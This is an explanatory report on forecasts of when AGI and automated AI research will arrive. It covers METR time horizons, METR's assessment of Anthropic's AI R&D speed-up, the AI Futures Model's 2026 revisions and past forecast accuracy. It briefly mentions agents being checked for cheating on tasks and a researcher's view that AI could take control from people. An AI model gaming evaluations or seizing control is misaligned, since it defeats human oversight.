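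Readers cannot settle the matter from the published evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the removed evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. It may, but METR also writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

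Anthropic's safety policy treats an AI-driven doubling in the pace of progress as an early warning, so the difference between "almost twice" and "twice" matters to the company. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version of its report was less definite, as Brinsa describes. There, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold.

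The assessment led others to bring their dates forward. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans, by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, and thinks AI could take control from people within six to twelve months.

### Time horizons and what they measure

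Time horizons offer a simpler way to reach a date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure because a score on an ordinary AI test, such as 70%, does not show what work the system could do outside the test. A time horizon measures the tasks a system can complete by how long they take a person, which gives a number that is easier to interpret and can keep rising.

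METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt over a hundred tasks. It defines the length of most tasks as the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, and reviewers check whether it cheated. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is always shorter.

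The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI agent works, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A 50% horizon of two hours means that a model succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, not on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

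An eight-hour horizon also would not mean that AI could do any job for a day. The people METR times are like new contractors who know nothing about the project, and an experienced employee would often finish the same task much faster. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that can be checked automatically, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

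### From three hours to a work-year

In the spring of 2026, the longest 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so the horizon would have to double about 9.3 times to reach a full work-year.

METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months, but its newer data suggest about every four months. The table shows when horizons would reach different lengths at each pace, counting from May 2026.

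| 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Four months each | Seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours) | 3.7 | Summer 2027 | Summer 2028 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2031 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | End of 2029 | Autumn 2032 |

The doubling time affects the date more than the exact target does. Assuming a doubling time of seven months instead of four delays the one-work-year target by more than two years. Tripling that target to three work-years adds only about six months at the faster pace and eleven at the slower one. If METR's 3.1 hours were twice the true figure, models would reach the one-work-year target one doubling later, a delay of four or seven months.

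The faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an online forum post, estimates that recent growth is about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributes the change to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies could increase spending on this training very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it makes up a large part, spending on it can grow only as fast as total spending, so the post predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Even so, it says the current rate suggests a median of three years to AGI.

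It is also unclear what a one-year horizon would mean for work in general, because METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. An AI might complete a year-long software project and still fail at a negotiation that would take a person an afternoon. The calculation gives a date for when AI can do long technical tasks with checkable results, which is closer to SAR than to AGI.

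### Why the measurements are becoming harder

By May 2026, METR was warning that estimates of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR often has to guess how long the longest tasks would take people, since timing them is harder. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than three and a half doublings, or more than 14 months of progress.

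METR responded by adding longer and less clearly defined tasks, which are harder to score. Its update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes fast progress that is becoming harder to measure. A computer can check whether code runs, but judging a research idea takes an expert. In one new task, METR asked models to design tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on tasks with checkable answers continued to follow an exponential trend.

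The forecasts depend on how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to this kind of judgement. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of this skill does not carry over. He extrapolated METR's trend using ECI scores and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That is 133 times the horizon he calculated from OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the one for Google, which implies horizons of about twelve minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google for real research tasks.

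Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours, and METR did not measure it. But even the 3.1 hours from the spring is about fifteen times as long as OpenAI's twelve minutes. Naam discusses several objections, including that some of the research tasks may be impossible. If more than one task in five were impossible at every length, no AI could reach 80% success at any length. His comparison therefore shows more about how unreliable agents are in ordinary research than about the longest work they can do.

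OpenAI's results also suggest that task length is not the main obstacle. Its agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about twelve minutes, and they still complete 46% of tasks ten to twenty times as long. If length were the main cause of failure, the success rate should fall much more steeply. Missing context and vague instructions can cause failure on short tasks as easily as on long ones, and a longer time horizon would not necessarily fix either problem.

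### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a computer simulation of AI research at a leading company. It is meant to include the feedback that simple extrapolations leave out, in which AI speeds up AI research. The forecaster enters estimates of how quickly computing power and the number of researchers will grow, how much AI helps with coding today, how fast AI's judgement about research improves, and how quickly new advances become harder to find.

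According to the article's audio version from LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025), the simulation has three stages: automating coding, automating research taste, and the intelligence explosion. Research taste means skill at choosing which experiments to run. In the first stage, AI helps the company write code faster, so it can run more experiments, within the limits of its chips. In the second, AI's taste improves, and AI replaces the weaker human researchers first and then the best ones. In the last stage, AI does all the research and improves itself.

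At each step the model multiplies the number of experiments by the quality of research taste to get research effort, R. It then works out how quickly software efficiency, S, improves. Software efficiency is how much capability the company gets from a given amount of computing power. The formula is

growth rate of S = R ÷ S^β

where β is a number that reflects how quickly research gets harder. Suppose β is 0.5 and software becomes four times as efficient. S^β has then doubled, so research effort must double just to keep the growth rate where it was. Progress accelerates only if automation raises R faster than that.

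Software efficiency multiplied by the computing power used for training gives "effective compute", which determines how capable the next AI is. A more capable AI automates more of the research, which raises R, and the cycle repeats. In August 2026 the modellers added the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from a better method, which made the fastest accelerations less likely.

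Nobody knows the correct inputs, so each forecaster gives a range for each one. The program draws values from those ranges many times and simulates a future for each draw. The model's probability that a milestone arrives by a certain date is the share of simulated futures in which it has arrived by then.

The modellers then adjust the result by judgement. In August, Brendan Halstead's simulations put the chance of an Automated Coder at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. He found this too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. Eli Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data, while Daniel Kokotajlo changed his very little.

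### Choosing the point at which coding is automated

The model requires a threshold for how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. The first version set this threshold as a time horizon, but Lifland and colleagues came to see this as a serious weakness because it was unclear which horizon would be long enough, or whether any would. In August they added two other methods and gave most weight to one based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

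A simplified version uses three of Kokotajlo's estimates: AI made coding twice as fast, its contribution was doubling every five months, and an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. A speed-up of 1 would mean that AI made no difference, so AI's contribution is the speed-up minus one. That contribution has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

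The starting value is hard to measure. A METR study found that AI made developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's staff estimated 4 times. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers, a starting value of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029, and a starting value of 4 gives September 2027. The doubling time comes largely from the same staff surveys, in which average uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, this means the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo chose five months after consulting other researchers.

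The other new method uses revenue. A leading company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, so the modellers extend that relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The methods are not fully independent, however, because one person chose the inputs for all of them, and the modellers acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

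### The revisions of 2026

The group's dates have moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 at the start of 2025, but it had moved to 2028 by February and to the end of 2029 by August, according to the AI Futures Project's own record. When the group published its new model that winter, newspapers reported another delay, and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The group has since brought its forecasts forward three times, so articles that still quote 2034 are out of date. The table shows the medians for an Automated Coder.

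| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April the group moved its forecasts earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than it expected. Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four or four and a half. Kokotajlo also decided that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of one work-year instead of three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

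Until August, the group had not said consistently whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of the modellers had assumed that governments would not. All three now forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Small differences between the dates forecast before and after August may therefore come from this change in assumptions.

The November revision was the largest and concerned SAR, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder because it also requires good judgement about research. In August Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of the three about the speed of AI progress, had given a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. Less than three months later, all the forecasters expected it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced the revision most.

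Lifland and colleagues calculated from that assessment that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. This is a much stronger claim than that AI makes researchers 1.7 times as productive, since researchers also need chips for their experiments. If progress grows only with the square root of labour when the number of chips stays the same, researchers would have to work 2.9 times as fast for progress to go 1.7 times as fast.

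The group used several methods to turn the new evidence into a date for SAR.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
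| Keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first three methods do not account for automation speeding up progress further, so their dates could be too late. But the staff estimates may be too optimistic, in which case the date based on them is too early. All five methods rely on much the same evidence from inside Anthropic, or on METR's interpretation of it, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they used data from different companies.

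### Where the model failed

METR's result was very unlikely under the August model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the fastest of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Either something unlikely had happened, METR's estimate was too high, or the model was wrong. The forecasters mostly thought the model was wrong and looked for the cause, but they called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

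This makes the February 2027 date in the table especially uncertain. To get it, the modellers discarded every simulated future in which AI's speed-up in November was far from 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than one future in 25 reached that level, and those that did tended to have extreme values for several inputs. The method assumes the equations are right and only the inputs were wrong. When the modellers also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, which ruled out many of the fastest futures, the date moved later.

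The forecast for SAR would be weaker, but not invalid, if METR's guess about the 80% were too high. A straight-line extension of Anthropic's recent progress still points to 2027, whatever caused the acceleration, as long as that cause continues. More experimental chips could sustain the current pace of progress for a while, but they would not produce the feedback that speeds it up further.

The group gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. This forecast depends on another step in the model, in which an AI that surpasses human AI researchers goes on to surpass experts in other fields through more of the same research. Tadepalli points out that METR's assessment contains no evidence for this step. People who expect AGI much later often accept that AI may soon automate AI research, but think progress elsewhere will depend on data that companies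 can collect only slowly, from fields where success is hard to define. METR's November tests partly support that view, since the AI models were weakest at tasks that needed judgement.

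## Why the estimates differ

LEAP's experts gave 2050 for AGI, while the AI Futures Project's modellers gave 2027 for SAR, a much narrower event. The modellers' closest equivalent to LEAP's AGI is what Lifland and colleagues call Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The middle of that range implies a median of about the start of 2028, so using this closer equivalent shortens the gap only from 23 years to 22. That still understates the disagreement, because the modellers' AI has to beat top experts and LEAP's only has to beat a 90th-percentile professional.

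### Assumptions built into the questions

The surveys and the modellers also make different assumptions about the world in which the AI arrives.

| Forecast | Must the system be on sale? | Stated assumption |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, HLMI | No | Science continues without major negative disruption |
| ESPAI, FAOL | No | None |
| LEAP, AGI | Yes, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists |
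| AI Futures Project, SAR | No | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

The modellers leave out every future in which governments or companies deliberately hold AI back. The Forecasting Research Institute's question does not exclude these futures, so a LEAP panelist who expects a long pause, or a law that keeps capable systems off the market, should give a later year. ESPAI's HLMI question is ambiguous because respondents might disagree about whether a ban on training large models counts as a major disruption to science.

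It is unclear how much LEAP's panelists allowed for regulation, but a rough calculation shows how much would explain the gap. Someone who otherwise agrees with the modellers might think AGI is 95% likely by 2050 if nobody slows it down. For their overall median to be 2050, they must also see a 47% chance of a slowdown that delays AGI past that year (0.95 × 0.53 is about 50%). A five-year pause, even if it were certain, would only move the date from 2028 to 2033. Few people expect governments to stop a profitable technology for more than twenty years, so regulation probably explains a minor part of the difference.

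The requirement that the system be on sale usually adds little time to a forecast. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, which hardly matters to a date in 2050. The requirement would matter more if companies stopped selling their best models. Field and colleagues asked their interviewees whether companies would release AI that can do AI research, and half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep it for themselves. Many thought that selling it would help competitors or use up scarce chips. One guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. Others thought companies need the revenue too badly to hold back. Even if one company did hold back, AGI as LEAP defines it would be delayed only until a competitor sold an equivalent system.

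### What the panel had not seen

LEAP's survey closed on 11 May 2026. OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem came out in September and METR's assessment of Anthropic in November, so the panel answered before seeing the evidence that most influenced the modellers.

When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. More than four-fifths of the increase that experts expected by December had already occurred.

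Nobody knows how far the panel's estimate would move if it answered again today. ESPAI's date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The same shift would bring LEAP's median forward to 2037, still nine years after the modellers' date. LEAP's panel has been steadier, at least when the Institute repeated its question about AI's effect on society.

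The modellers' earlier forecasts are a better guide, because they show how large the gap was before the autumn. In April 2026, the month LEAP's survey opened, they already expected an Automated Coder at least twenty years before the panel's date for AGI. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their timelines had not changed much. Because of the autumn evidence, Kokotajlo then moved his date for SAR one to two years earlier and Lifland moved his at least two years earlier, which widened the existing gap.

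### What company employees know

Employees of AI companies use models before the public can, and they see results that their employers never publish. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that seeing the pace of progress first-hand had done much to convince people inside. They had heard many arguments for why progress would stop, and had seen those arguments turn out to be false. Outsiders cannot check these impressions, nor can they check the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

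Secret evidence does not seem to be the main reason for early dates. The AI Futures Project's modellers forecast early dates, but they work outside the AI companies, and the METR report that influenced them most is public. Ege Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind and presumably knows about some of its unreleased work, yet his median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast episode from late November.

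Private information also goes out of date quickly, so someone who has used a model six months before its release has an advantage in forecasting the next year but much less of one in forecasting the 2040s. Good internal evidence about whether AI is speeding up its own development would be an exception, because forecasts of early arrival depend on that speedup.

### Incentives on both sides

AI companies have motives for naming early dates. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the leading companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, and do so by managing investors' expectations. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that when METR published its assessment, Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Early dates may also attract recruits who want to work on something momentous,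 and they give companies a reason to ask for favourable policies now. In a March 2025 submission on the American government's plan for AI, Anthropic said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

The usual reply to the suspicion that industry forecasts are publicity is that the companies are investing too much of their own money for publicity to be the only motive. Sarma and colleagues cite an early 2025 figure of more than $300 billion a year for spending on AI infrastructure by firms such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. By comparison, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade.

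The spending is good evidence that executives expect AI to be very valuable, but weak evidence of when they expect AGI. A company that thought AGI would earn it $1 trillion should be willing to spend $100 billion on a 10% chance of building it. If it expected only $200 billion, it would need a 50% chance to justify the same spending. An outsider cannot distinguish these cases from the spending alone, and the data centres also earn money from ordinary products. Sarma and colleagues add that a firm may invest mainly because it fears a competitor getting there first, and that the biggest investors are often the companies making the boldest forecasts. Their spending is therefore not independent evidence for their forecasts.

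Financial motives explain the modellers' dates less well. The modellers want the companies to pause, which people trying to raise the companies' share prices would be unlikely to request. A group that warns about AI can also gain attention and donations from early dates, but the AI Futures Project published later dates too during 2025, when the evidence seemed to support them.

Academics have the opposite incentive. One professor told Field and colleagues that in academia "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A company researcher said that academics feared losing funding if they discussed recursive self-improvement, and another interviewee said they risked looking like crackpots. Researchers who remember the field's many broken promises also have some reason to expect another disappointment. These accounts are believable, but Field and colleagues interviewed 25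 of the 182 people they invited, and impressions of a research culture can mislead. Interviewees with links to China described widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion, yet ESPAI respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did.

The charge against academics also does not apply to most of LEAP's experts. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 of the 277 experts were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and the other 157 were economists and research staff at policy think tanks. Those 157 may have their own reasons to expect slow change, but AI's past failures did not shape their careers.

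Not all academics expect slow progress, either. The professor who told Field and colleagues about academia's habit of criticism also saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), experienced workers judged AI's answers to more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

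That forecast and LEAP's 2050 date can both be right, because Mertens and colleagues counted minimally sufficient work as a success. But the study suggests that a forecaster's method affects the date at least as much as their employer does. Researchers who extend a recent trend tend to get early dates wherever they work.

### Who chooses to work where

Company researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities for the leading AI companies. This could make opinion in companies and universities differ even if nobody had secret information, had a financial motive or changed their mind. Suppose that 40 of 100 new PhDs expect AGI within ten years and 60 do not. If half of the believers and a tenth of the doubters join AI companies and the rest stay in universities, 77% of the companies' recruits (20 of 26) will expect AGI within ten years, compared with 27% of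 those who stay in universities (20 of 74).

Forecasting groups also select their members, which can have a very large effect on their estimates. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compares two groups of superforecasters who used the same definition of AGI. In 2022, a group of 33 put the chance of AGI by 2048 at 25%. A year later, Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a much stronger interest in AI, put the chance by 2030 at about 28%. The two groups had similar skills but gave similar probabilities for dates about 18 years apart, a gap nearly as large as the one between LEAP and the modellers.

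Selection cannot account for all 18 years, because ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and Samotsvety's own dates had moved considerably earlier since 2022. The comparison also cannot show whether people who follow AI closely give early dates because they know more, or follow it closely because they already thought AGI was near.

### Whether automated research speeds itself up

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone had the same information and nothing to gain. Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed theirs on Patel's podcast. Kokotajlo gives a better than 50% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Patel's summary lists Erdil's figure as around 20%, but in the conversation Erdil says 10% to 20% over the next three years, or until almost the end of 2029.

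The estimates differ mainly because forecasters disagree about the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI keeps speeding up its own development even though its developer has a fixed number of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil accepts that this could happen, but doubts that it would last long enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months.

That would be a twentyfold speed-up. The modellers calculate that, if the number of chips stays the same, progress might grow with the square root of research labour. A company would then need 400 times as much labour to reach that speed. If progress grew only with the cube root, it would need 8,000 times as much.

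Automated researchers might supply even the larger amount of labour. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, cites an estimate that companies will be able to run millions of them at once by 2027. It is harder to know whether any such rule still holds when labour grows a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same. If some experiments are unavoidable, extra researchers will have to wait for their results. Hastings-Woodhouse also cites a study which found that the biggest past advances in algorithms needed large increases in computing power to develop and test. Computing power came up as a possible limit on automated research in 11 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues.

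Kokotajlo's argument has several steps. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. He expects that progress would then probably accelerate a great deal, and that AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person to learn the same thing, would disappear fairly quickly. If three such steps each have an 80% chance, the chance that all of them happen before the deadline is 51%; at 60% each, it is 22%. Two people can therefore differ as much as Kokotajlo and Erdil while disagreeing only moderately about each step.

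The difference looks even larger when each of them names a date. Suppose that an intelligence explosion would bring AGI before 2029, and that without one AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2030 and 2060. A forecaster who gives the explosion a 55% chance has a median before 2029, one who gives it 20% has a median of 2041, and one who rules it out has a median of 2045. To reach LEAP's 2050, a forecaster would also have to expect ordinary progress to be slower than in this example. Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that their probabilities are not hugely different, although one expects superintelligence next year and the other expects full automation in 2040.

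Other forecasters have been closer to Erdil. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in forecasting AI gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. The forecasters' estimate rose to 18% if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, so even then most did not expect progress to triple in speed. They answered before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had already doubled. Erdil has also changed his mind. In an earlier episode of Patel's podcast, he argued that AGI would take another three decades.

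### Whether present methods are enough

An intelligence explosion could also fail to happen because today's kind of AI lacks something that more computing power and training will not provide. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known defender of this view. As Sarma and colleagues summarise it, he argues that models trained to predict the next piece of text lack an internal model of the world, sensory experience of it and any real ability to plan. He proposes systems that learn abstract representations by observing the world.

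LeCun made the argument in 2022, and part of it now looks wrong, since an AI system that could not plan would hardly have solved a Millennium Prize problem. The argument is stronger today if it rests on judgement rather than planning. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which. The student added that AI models tend to learn what is typical in their data instead of what is exceptional. Two other interviewees also thought that AI could easily produce many ideas but would have trouble recognising the good ones.

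AI's success in mathematics does not refute this objection, because a computer can check a proof immediately. It may take years to learn whether a new research direction is useful, so there is little quick feedback to train on. METR's November tests, in which models did badly at designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, are consistent with this. But the tests covered only a few tasks and cannot show whether the weakness will last.

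Kokotajlo accepts that current systems have serious limitations, but he expects automated researchers to find the methods that remove them. So a sceptic who argues that present methods are insufficient, and that transformative AI will therefore arrive around 2050, also has to assume that AI built with those methods will not help much in finding better ones. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, takes a position between the two. He thinks AI is making AI research easier, and expected a year or more of rapid progress, but he does not think this will lead to a sudden takeoff.

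Even the sceptics often give earlier dates than LEAP. In October 2024 LeCun wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer. If he is right about the methods and roughly right about the date, AGI will arrive in the early to mid-2030s. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that it might take much longer because companies can keep increasing the computing power used for training until about 2030, but after that the cost would approach the limits of what even the American economy could sustain. If AGI has not arrived by then, its chance of arriving in any given year may start to fall.

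### Evidence that would close the gap

Survey organisers could remove the first two causes in the table within months by changing or repeating their questions. Removing the last two depends on research that may take years.

| Cause of the gap | Evidence that would remove it |
|---|---|
| Different assumptions about slowdowns and sale | Both groups forecast the same system's first existence and first sale, with and without a slowdown |
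| Timing of the survey | LEAP puts its AGI question to the same panelists again |
| Private information | Outside assessors publish full measurements from several companies |
| Incentives | Company staff and academics give anonymous forecasts, for comparison with what they say in public |
| Selection | A survey follows the same researchers before and after they change employers |
| Compounding or bottlenecks | Companies measure how progress changes when AI does more of the research but the number of chips stays the same |
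| Sufficiency of present methods | Researchers compare the long-run results of projects chosen by AI with those chosen by leading scientists |

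## How past forecasts have turned out

LEAP's panelists, the AI Futures Project's modellers and the heads of AI companies have all made short-range forecasts as well as long-range ones, and some of the short-range forecasts can now be checked. Of these, most forecasts of what AI would be able to do predicted slower progress than occurred.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared his own and other people's forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He now thinks he underestimated the pace. By his reckoning, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. He found company leaders slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually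 took six to eighteen months.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, Todd 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
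| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

Todd made higher forecasts than most people for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. His forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

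His ranking of the groups does not hold on every question. Superforecasters predicted a slightly longer time horizon than experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and AI systems passed the public's forecast of three hours while the survey was still open.

Specialists have also underestimated the pace of progress. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly twelve hours, and by March Cotra had raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours, which is far longer than METR can reliably measure.

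Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. He also misread test scores by looking at the points gained instead of the growth rate. A score that rises from 2% to 4% will next reach 8% and then 16% if it keeps doubling, but someone who expects two more points each time will forecast 6% and 8%.

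### The Millennium Prize problem

The largest error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. On 8 September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). The problem is whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have smooth solutions or can "blow up", producing infinite speeds. OpenAI's AI proved that they can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

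Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports that mathematicians are arguing about who deserves the credit, but the forecast was wrong either way. By late November, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) listed other problems that people had solved with substantial help from AI, including the Riemann hypothesis and a version of Navier–Stokes without the outside force.

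Other groups had forecast similar events, though their conditions differed.

| Who forecast, and when | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Founders of Harmonic, an AI mathematics company, 2024 | People and AI together solve a Millennium problem | By 2028 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem of this kind | Median of about 2054 |
| LEAP's experts, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
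| Todd, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem | 7% by the end of 2027 |
| Seventeen Metaculus users, June 2026 | AI solves one independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median of December 2035 |

LEAP's 60% figure comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The last forecast comes from *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), on the forecasting site Metaculus. Its peer-review requirement could delay the date by years after a correct proof exists. Harmonic's founders also expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved by 2029, according to *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*. Both of the company's forecasts were too late, even though it had an interest in promising quick results. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. The AI critic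 Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

A median forecast can be sound even if the event arrives early. Suppose a researcher gave the solution a 50% chance of arriving by 2054, and the same chance of arriving in each year that it had not yet arrived. She would have given it about a 4% chance of arriving in the first 21 months, close to Todd's 7%. Even for a careful forecaster, a few of every hundred events given a 4% chance will happen. The miss looks worse because it was not the only early result. The Riemann hypothesis followed two months later, which would not have happened if Navier–Stokes had been a lucky exception.

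Some mathematicians adjusted their forecasts in time. In May 2026 AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. One contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) bet that progress was not about to level off, and that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected. This prediction came true within four months.

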